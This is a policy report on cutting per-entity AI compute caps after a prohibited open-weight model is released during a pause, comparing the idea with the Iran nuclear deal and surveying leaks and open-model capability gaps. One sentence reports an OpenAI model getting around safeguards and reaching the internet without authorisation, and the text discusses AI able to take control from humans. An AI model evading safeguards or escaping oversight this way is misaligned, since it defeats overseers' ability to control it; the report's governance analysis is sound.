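# Lowering compute caps after an unauthorised open-weight release during an AI pause

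## What an AI pause would limit, and why the limits might have to move

A pause on AI development would mean that governments stop anyone, including themselves, from building AI systems beyond an agreed point. Proposals differ on where to set that point and how long the pause should last, from months to decades. Most rely on hardware, because training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and can be counted by inspectors.

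A breach of such a pause would be unusually hard to reverse if somebody stole, leaked or deliberately published a model more capable than the rules allow, and people around the world downloaded copies. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong in September 2026, briefly proposes responding to such a breach by reducing the amount of computing hardware that any one organisation may hold. Nobody has tried this, because no pause is in force, but the proposal draws on older ideas about limits that tighten over time.

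### Chips, operations and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips. Because these chips differ in speed, policy proposals usually measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip.

A chip works by doing simple arithmetic very fast. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that stood near the frontier in 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. (10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.)

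The number of chips a developer has limits how fast it can compute, but not how many FLOP it can eventually use. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 100 can complete it in more than nine months.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers start with pre-training, a long and expensive stage in which the model gains general abilities from a large body of data. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance to make it follow instructions or work through hard problems, and it usually costs far less. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it also requires chips.

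OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an API, which takes a customer's request and returns the model's output. This lets them refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People who have the weights can run the model on their own chips and post-train it for a new purpose, including to remove its safeguards.

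### Four different limits

The phrase "compute limit" covers at least three separate rules, and a pause might add another that concerns what a model can do.

A per-entity compute cap limits how much AI chip capacity one organisation may hold, whatever it uses the chips for. It mostly slows organisations down. With half the chips, an organisation takes about twice as long to finish a given training run, tries fewer experiments at once, and can run fewer copies of an AI system that helps with its research. But it could still train a forbidden model slowly while staying within the cap. The cap also doesn't limit the total capacity that all organisations hold. If several of them pool their work or rent capacity from one another, the cap achieves little unless the rule defines them as a single entity.

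Most treaty proposals rely instead on a training threshold, a ceiling on the FLOP that may go into one training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, attributes this preference to the fact that compute is physical and has a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can detect, measure and withhold it. The campaign group PauseAI also counts a model's parameters, roughly the number of its weights, though others think compute is easier to monitor. Training FLOP are only a rough proxy for capability. A developer can improve an existing model through post-training that stays well under the threshold, or use more compute at inference so that the same model works longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme, which concentrates on training, leaves the inference gap open, and they write that controlling inference would require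 more invasive measures.

An unmonitored-cluster limit sets the largest group of chips that may operate outside inspected facilities. It is meant to prevent large runs in secret. It doesn't restrict what chips inside inspected facilities may do, which needs a separate rule. The limit also depends on inspectors finding hidden clusters. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post that presents a July 2026 paper on the subject, puts the size below which detection becomes unreliable at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and possibly higher if the owner tries to conceal the cluster. The law could therefore forbid unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips while one several hundred times that size went unnoticed.

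Supporters of a pause worry about what models can do, and they care about chips and FLOP only because these help make models more capable. A permitted capability threshold addresses the worry directly by setting how capable a model may be during the pause. Governments might freeze the whole field at the level of today's best model, freeze each company at its current level, or rule out particular abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon. The threshold applies to a model however little compute its developers used to train it. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and the result can go out of date when users find better ways to prompt or post-train it. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and they therefore favour setting conservative limits on training beforehand.

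In principle, the compute limits are there to keep models below the capability threshold. The right limits depend on how much compute it takes to get from the models people already have to the models the pause forbids, and that amount changes over time.

### Why a fixed number stops working

One reason the limits might have to move is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed fall by a factor of three each year. If that trend held during a pause, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that had once required 2.7 × 10^25. To hold capability steady, the authorities would have to lower the training threshold from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The trend is an average, and a single advance can exceed it. By the estimate that Scher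 and colleagues use, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

By the same arithmetic, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents that fell by two-thirds each year would be about a fifth of one H100 after four years, which is within the range of home computers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, estimates in its *Summary* of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into better methods, so that the limits need not fall so far.

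Publishing stronger weights gives a would-be violator a more advanced starting point, even if training methods have not improved. Suppose that turning the best permitted model into a dangerous one would take 10^25 FLOP, and that somebody then publishes a model that needs only 10^23 FLOP of post-training to become dangerous. On the assumptions used earlier, the release cuts the time needed on 1,000 H100s from more than nine months to about three days. These figures are invented and cover only chip time, not the time people need to work out what to train and how, but they show why a compute cap that looked safe before a release may not be safe after it.

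They also show that the effect depends on which limit is lowered. Lowering the training threshold from 10^24 to, say, 3 × 10^23 would still allow the remaining run in this example, and no rule can undo pre-training that somebody else has paid for and given away. A smaller stock of chips would at least make the remaining work take longer.

### Ceilings meant to fall

The idea of a falling limit goes back at least to March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in TIME to an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum post, reproduces the central passages of his article. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and the tracking of every AI chip sold. He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone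 may use in training, and wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." He did not specify where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023), Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti and Wasil considered both thresholds imperfect proxies for capability and expected them to come down, because algorithmic progress, and even new prompting techniques, would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year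 to review the Moratorium Threshold, and an international agency, once negotiated, would take over adjustments.

The Miotti and Wasil draft would have each state prohibit possessing, transferring or using a system above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as developing one, so merely keeping a leaked copy of such a system would be a breach. But the draft's example of how a state might stop a dangerous model from spreading is withdrawing API access, which has no effect on weights already in circulation.

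The most detailed of these schemes is the agreement by Scher and colleagues already mentioned, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The coalition would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Member states would track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. A technical body could revise the thresholds as the field developed, but an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could veto its changes.

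The 16-chip rule does not limit how many chips anyone may own. A company could hold 100,000 H100s under the agreement if it kept them in monitored facilities and used them only for permitted work such as inference on existing models. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that so many surviving chips would let a state that abandoned the agreement move fast. They accept that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might leave such a state a decade or more away from the infrastructure it needed. They chose the more permissive design anyway, to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on verification and enforcement. A per-entity compute cap would therefore be an addition to MIRI's scheme, and governments would have to adopt one before anybody could lower it.

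Yudkowsky, and later Miotti and Wasil, had in mind a limit that falls gradually as methods improve. MIRI's broader wording would also let the technical body respond to other kinds of developments. Even so, the limits under revision are mainly FLOP thresholds. *AI breakout time* instead ties the cut to a single event, the public appearance of a prohibited model, and applies it to the chips an organisation holds.

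### The position in early December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. A year later, no government has adopted it or any comparable pause, but people inside the industry now talk more openly about slowing down.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask for a slowdown. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories went further and endorsed a slower pace for their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation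 (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

The most recent round began on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to Business Standard, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The delay is partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up some of the lost time. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each successive threshold. This would be a kind of capability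 threshold that rises as safeguards improve.

None of this caps chips or FLOP, and a company that postpones a training run by six weeks keeps all its hardware. Amodei does want binding rules, because he thinks some companies will not follow voluntary measures. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, lists among his proposals a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

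His view is close to the president's. Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he added that "we have to watch it". Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But an international pause on the MIRI model would need the White House's support, which it does not currently have.

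It would also need China's cooperation, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for a channel through which each side can tell the other about incidents. That channel is the closest existing arrangement to what two governments would need if a dangerous model leaked, but the quoted passages don't define an incident or set any limit on training or chips.

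Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Bessent also said that it did not change the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chip controls as one of the main unsettled disputes between the two leaders. They expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

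## The proposal to keep violators years away from dangerous AI

*AI breakout time* proposes that governments set the limits of a pause so that a well-resourced team that broke the rules would still need years to build a gravely dangerous system. The essay calls this interval the breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy, and models the proposal on the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the essay is about this warning time, and only two sentences near the end cover cutting compute after a release. The author wrote quickly, hoping that people would discuss breakout time before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September 2026, and warns at the start that parts of the essay are probably underspecified.

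### Working back from the danger

The essay first defines dangerous capability as AI that could take control from humans on its own, or that individuals could use to cause mass casualties, for instance with a biological weapon. When it gives numbers, it replaces the first half of this definition with full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself without human help. A system could presumably improve itself for some time before it could take control, so the later definition gives a shorter time to danger. The estimate would also have to use whichever of the two dangers came first, and a model may be much closer to one than to the other.

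Next, somebody has to estimate how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the models already available to the dangerous ones. The author expects progress to be fastest near the end, because existing models help researchers fine-tune systems, improve training pipelines and investigate new ideas, so that getting from 80% to 100% of the way takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless in itself but still a bad place to stop, since a violator could cover the remaining distance before anyone noticed.

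Governments would then set the limits so that the estimate came to at least two to three years. The aim is to be confident of only one year, which would give slow institutions time to react, though the proposal describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary. The rest is a margin for error. If officials aim for three years and the estimate is three times too long, they still have a year, whereas aiming for one year would leave them four months. By this reasoning the lower end of the proposed range looks too low, because the same error in a two-year estimate would leave eight months.

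Keeping violators even two years away from dangerous AI would be hard from where the industry stands. The author thinks full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates of progress, and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a pause somehow removed every closed model, violators would have to start from open weights, and adding the two estimates would put them 18 to 32 months away. That assumes the pace of a whole industry with no cap on its chips, which a lone violator would struggle to match. Still, only part of the range reaches two years and none of it reaches three, so limits on chips would have to add the rest of the delay.

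### Trading chips against capability

Officials could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. The author suggests that a pause that allows models up to OpenAI's GPT-6 and at most N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allows models up to Anthropic's Fable 5.0, a weaker model, and at most 2N chips. If research speed depended only on the number of chips, this would mean that a team starting from GPT-6 had half as much work left as a team starting from Fable 5.0. The factor of two is less certain than the general point that stronger models require a lower chip cap, because the author offers no measurement to support the example and research also depends on people, data and ideas.

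In another example, the pause permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, while the best open-weight model is only as good as Model 5. Somebody then leaks a research method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The author thinks the authority in charge should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's weights and making Model 7 the new ceiling. The author calls this a toy example because a 20% gain in efficiency is not the same as a 20% gain in capability.

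The authority has this option only because Model 8 is closed. Its owner can delete it, and everyone else still has nothing better than Model 5. If somebody published the weights of a Model 9, deleting Model 8 would achieve very little, because any violator could start from Model 9. The authority would no longer control the starting point, and the main thing it could still change would be the number of chips.

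### The rule for releases

The author proposes that if a rogue actor releases a powerful open-weight model that exceeds the permitted capability threshold, "the maximum allowable compute held by any one entity should be reduced correspondingly." The author reasons that such a release forces the threshold upwards, and that a lower cap per entity would slow everyone's progress from there.

"Correspondingly" most naturally means that the cap should fall far enough to restore the old breakout time, but the essay gives no formula, and the word could equally mean a cut in proportion to how far the released model exceeds the threshold. The essay mentions an authority that oversees the pause but doesn't specify who would sit on it or how it would decide. It sets no deadline for holders to give up their surplus chips, and it doesn't discuss whether the cap would ever rise again, for instance if the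 released model turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. It is also unclear whether using the released model becomes legal once the threshold has moved. If the model is already gravely dangerous when it comes out, the breakout time is zero and no cut can restore it.

These gaps are forgivable in a short essay but would cause trouble in a treaty. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, blames vague wording for the failure of two early agreements with Iran. In 2003 Iran promised to suspend all uranium enrichment. Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts and the gas that centrifuges process, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom thought it could not, and the agreement collapsed in less than a year. A second agreement, in 2004, committed Iran to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans believed this meant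 giving up enrichment permanently, Iran disagreed, and that agreement collapsed too.

Acton sees the same fault in the memorandum that the United States and Iran concluded in June 2026, which commits Iran to maintain the "current status quo" without defining it. He contrasts all these cases with the 2015 nuclear deal, which set out its limits, inspections and benefits in 159 pages. If a pause treaty required governments to cut compute "correspondingly", they would probably argue over what the word meant while a dangerous model was spreading.

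### How the Iran deal bought a year

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for restrictions on its nuclear activities. Iran reached the deal with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. According to Malay Mail (2026), they wanted to extend the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year.

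A uranium bomb needs uranium with a high share of one isotope, uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. In the deal's technical annex, EEAS's *Annex I*, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. It also agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. It could keep another 1,044 at Fordow, an underground site, but could not enrich uranium there. This left Iran with 6,104 centrifuges, down from nearly 20,000, according to the Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*. Iran also had to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, according to Senator Manchin's office's *Overview of the Iran Deal*.

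The Iran deal's cap on enriched uranium mattered as much as its cap on centrifuges, because a country that already has partly enriched uranium has less work left to do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in four weeks with about 30,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,800 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%. With only 300 kg, it would have needed about 65,000 centrifuges to do so in the same time. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the number of centrifuges, Iran would have needed about 51 weeks with the 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg that the deal allowed, and about 24 weeks with the same centrifuges and 1,800 kg.

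The breakout essay applies this trade to AI, with the uranium stockpile corresponding to the model a violator starts from and the centrifuges to chips. Critics noticed the trade during the Iran negotiations. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argued that with 4,000 to 6,500 centrifuges running, negotiators had only two ways to reach even a nominal breakout time of one year, one of which was to shrink the stockpile.

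The one-year figure covered only the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. Iran would then have had to turn the material into a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* estimates that these steps would take several months or longer, so a usable weapon was probably more than a year away. It also considers a country very unlikely to take such a risk for a single untested weapon. An AI breakout time would likewise end before any harm was done. Someone planning a biological attack would still have to make and release the agent, but an AI system able to take control on its own might face no comparable delay.

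Better centrifuges were the nuclear counterpart of algorithmic progress, and the Iran deal handled them mostly by restricting research. Iran could test certain advanced centrifuges, at first singly or in small groups, and needed a joint commission's approval before building prototypes of new types. The deal's limits expired on a timetable, and the main penalty for breaking them was the return of sanctions. Barack Obama said in an interview published by the public radio station WUNC that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have centrifuges so fast that the breakout time would have "shrunk almost down to zero." The breakout essay instead calls for limits that officials can tighten when circumstances change.

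### After the American withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Acton recounts that three months earlier, Trump's own director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, which the Arms Control Association (2024) describes as a response to the withdrawal. In *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, Levite (2021) puts the breakout time at about three months by February 2021. By then Iran had deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, which enriched uranium three to five times faster than the old ones. It was soon enriching to 60%.

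The breakout essay attributes the Iran deal's failure to reasons largely unconnected with this way of setting limits. Iran kept to the limits until 2018 and they worked as the negotiators expected, which supports that view. But according to the Atlantic Council, Trump objected to the expiry dates and the sanctions relief, as well as to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The expiry dates were part of the mechanism, and Iran is unlikely to have accepted the limits without sanctions relief. So the design was at least one reason the deal was politically vulnerable. An AI pause with adjustable caps might avoid the complaint about expiry dates, but organisations that had agreed to one cap might then object to a lower one.

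Levite's proposals for repairing the Iran nuclear deal are the closest precedent for the rule on releases. Iran had learned how to build and run better centrifuges, and nobody could erase that knowledge. Going back to the 2015 limits would have left its breakout time well below a year. Levite therefore wanted tighter limits on what negotiators could still control. Iran would send its advanced centrifuges to a third country for storage and disable or convert the plants that had housed them. He also wanted inspectors to enforce the deal's ban on weapons research, which the parties had never put into practice.

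In both cases, an irreversible change has shortened the breakout time, and a deeper cut elsewhere is supposed to lengthen it again. Such a cut is politically difficult. In Levite's version, Iran had to agree to it, and the parties never revived the deal.

### Uranium and weights

A capable model can help researchers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. The breakout essay acknowledges this difference and treats it as a reason for a wide margin. Uranium enrichment also gets easier towards the end, because the early stages remove most of the unwanted isotope. An Associated Press report in Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, describes uranium at 60% as "a short, technical step" from 90%. Engineers can calculate how much work that step takes, but nobody can yet calculate as confidently how much a newly published model would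 speed up AI research. Officials would therefore know an AI breakout time much less precisely than Iran's.

The larger difference is that governments can take uranium back. Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of it abroad to comply with the deal, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Nobody can recall published weights or count the remaining copies, so in this respect they are more like Iran's knowledge of centrifuges than its uranium. A published model also shortens the breakout time of every organisation with enough chips to use it, whereas Iran's progress shortened only its own. The authority would have to plan for the most capable of these organisations, which might well be a government.

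The parties to an AI pause would also have less power over one another. In 2015 six powers, including the United States and China, negotiated with Iran, a much weaker country already under sanctions. A pause would have to bind the United States and China themselves. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI, with red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, but not for enforcement. The breakout essay is more optimistic and treats Iran as the harder case, because Washington's relations with it have been far worse than those with China. That may be right about the chances of reaching an agreement, but it helps less if China or the United States later refuses a lower cap, since neither would be as easy to punish as Iran was.

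### Declared chips and hidden ones

A breakout estimate depends on knowing what the violator started with. Suppose a company with 50,000 declared chips in an inspected data centre expels the inspectors and begins training a prohibited model. Other governments know roughly how many chips it has and when it started, so they can estimate how long they have to respond. If the cap had been lowered to 25,000 beforehand, and the company had complied, the training would take about twice as long. Levite thought that a year gave diplomacy an adequate chance in the Iranian case and that three months made success much less likely. Extra months would be valuable here for the same reason, and this is the case in which a lower cap has the effect proposed in the breakout essay.

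Lowering the cap would not take any chips from a covert project, because its owner never declared them and they don't count towards the cap. A secret team could also use the published weights as easily as anyone else. A hidden cluster of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, the edge of reliable detection mentioned earlier, could do 10^25 FLOP in about a month, whatever the legal cap. This assumes the same 40% efficiency as before. The project might also start without anyone noticing, in which case even a long breakout time would give little or no warning. *Is a pause enforceable?* examines eight proposals for verifying or enforcing a pause and identifies detecting hidden capacity as the determining problem.

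The negotiators with Iran faced both problems and used different tools for each. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones, which the Arms Control Association calls a "sneak-out". The caps on centrifuges and uranium applied to declared sites. To find secret ones, the deal relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who were to follow nuclear material from the mine onwards and could demand access to suspicious places. A few months before the final agreement, FPRI doubted that the inspections under negotiation would be intrusive enough to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges.

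Those inspections have since broken down. Iran stopped admitting inspectors to its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In November the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to at or near 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never opened to inspection, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Outsiders can still guess at Iran's breakout time, but they can no longer check the quantities they would need to calculate it.

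AI chips would be harder to account for at the outset than Iran's enrichment equipment was. Iran had no bomb in 2015, and most of its known equipment stood in a few places that inspectors already visited. Companies and governments around the world already own large numbers of AI chips, and according to the breakout essay, these are not yet well monitored. The essay leaves the question of how to control them to other writers. If controls did account for most chips, lowering the cap might hinder secret projects by taking hardware out of private hands before anyone could divert it. But it might also give an organisation that was about to lose half its chips a reason to hide some.

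## Detecting a release and measuring what it changes

Before an authority could take chips under this rule, it would have to establish that a model's weights had become public and that the model was more capable than the pause allowed. The release is usually easy to confirm once strangers are sharing copies. Judging the model's capability takes testing, and the results depend a good deal on who tests it and how hard they try.

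### Which events would trigger the rule

The trigger in *AI breakout time* is a rogue actor releasing a powerful open-weight model above the permitted capability threshold. This wording fits some of the ways capability can spread better than others. The table assumes the model is above the threshold.

| Event | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Thieves steal weights and keep them | No, because nobody has released anything |
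| Thieves or an insider publish the weights | Yes |
| A company in a member state publishes its own model | Yes |
| A developer in a state outside the pause publishes a model | Probably, if such a developer counts as a rogue actor |
| Somebody leaks a training method but no weights | No, the essay would lower the permitted capability threshold instead |

Theft without publication may be the most dangerous event in the table, because the thief might be a government with plenty of chips and the authority might never find out. Even if it did, only the thief's breakout time would have changed, so lowering everyone else's compute cap would do little good.

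A developer outside the pause does not break the rules by releasing its weights, because they don't apply to it. But those weights are as useful to a violator as stolen ones, so the reason for lowering the caps still holds, even though member states would be giving up chips because of a release they could not have prevented.

The wording also doesn't cover leaks of permitted models. In the essay's toy example, the pause allows a closed Model 8 while the best open-weight model is Model 5. If somebody published Model 8, the cap would not change, because Model 8 is not above the threshold. The shortest breakout time would not change either, since Model 8's owner could always have started from that model. But every organisation with enough chips could now start from it too, so the authority would have many more potential violators to watch. To cover such leaks, a treaty would need a second trigger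 tied to the best model the public can download.

### Leaks so far

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began passing copies directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these could not remove copies from private machines. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

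Taking down a link can slow a model's spread, which may be worth doing in the first hours. But once the weights are released, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse or improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

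None of the 2025 and 2026 incidents described here made a leading closed model's weights public, though some could be mistaken for weight leaks. In March 2026 a misconfigured website at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the model itself stayed with the company. In April, Anthropic investigated reports that outsiders had reached a preview of Mythos through a contractor's systems. 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг Anthropic* describes a group that used the model from 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its restricted-access programme. Anthropic could still cut off this kind of access.

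Thieves got some weights from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that the company at first found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said that they had, and that the material included incomplete model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of files were exposed.

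A company that was cooperating with investigators took almost five weeks to tell the public that the theft included model weights. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were near the frontier. But if thieves took a prohibited model and waited before publishing it, they could have a similar head start on the authority.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A leak matters more the further the leaked model is ahead of what people can already download. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models were behind the best models overall. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.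 The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This is a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and treated an open model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

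They also warn that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing the two kinds of benchmark, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faulty hosting of the open models may explain some of the difference. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. An index can't include these models if nobody outside the company has tested them, yet they are probably the ones an authority would worry most about losing.

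UK AISI tested only cyber abilities. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on whole attacks against simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier.

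The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It declines to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later evidence suggests that the cyber gap has not closed further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These estimates are close to the six to eight months that *AI breakout time* assumes.

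All of them describe an industry moving at full speed. If a pause held the most advanced models at their current level but let other developers catch up, the best open models might reach the permitted level within a year, after which a leak of a permitted model would add little. If the pause froze every company at its current level, the gap would remain, and a leak could still do as much damage.

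### What users can add to published weights

A test on the day of release measures the model as its developer left it, and further post-training can quickly make the result out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that the new model uses the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

The gains look large. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in a comparison by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai claims 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two GLM scores come from different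 testers, one of them the developer, so the difference is only a rough guide. Z.ai has skilled staff and data that most users lack, but others could download GLM-5.2, and a well-funded group could have attempted something similar without repeating the pre-training.

OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with the original, other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. The original scored zero on one set of written questions only because it refused to answer them. The models were generally strong on long written answers and on practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down, but they were far worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

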